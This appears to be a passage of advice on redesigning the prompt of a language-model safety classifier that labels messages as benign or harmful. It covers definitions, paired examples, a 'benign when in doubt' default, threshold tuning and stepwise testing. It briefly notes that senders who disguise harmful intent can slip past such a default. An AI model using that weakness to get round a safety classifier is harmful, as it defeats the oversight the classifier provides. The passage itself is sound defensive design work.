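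The definition of "benign" comes first because Willner and Chakrabarti recommend putting the most common category first and stating exclusions before inclusions. The four examples form two pairs, each with similar subjects but different purposes, to make the model less likely to classify a message by its subject alone. None of the examples should appear in the test messages.

The new instruction makes "benign" the default when the model is in doubt, whereas the old one was to treat every small doubt as a reason for a more cautious label. OpenAI's sample spam policy has a similar rule, which lowers the severity by one level when a case is unclear. With this default, a sender who hides a harmful purpose well enough will get through. An operator who can't accept that can lower the threshold on the probability of "harmful" and measure how many false alarms come with the extra detections.

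The rewrite changes the labels, definitions, examples and default at once. In BELLS-O, longer instructions alone changed some models' accuracy by about ten points. The team should therefore add the changes one at a time, starting with the shorter label list, and run the full set of test messages after each.
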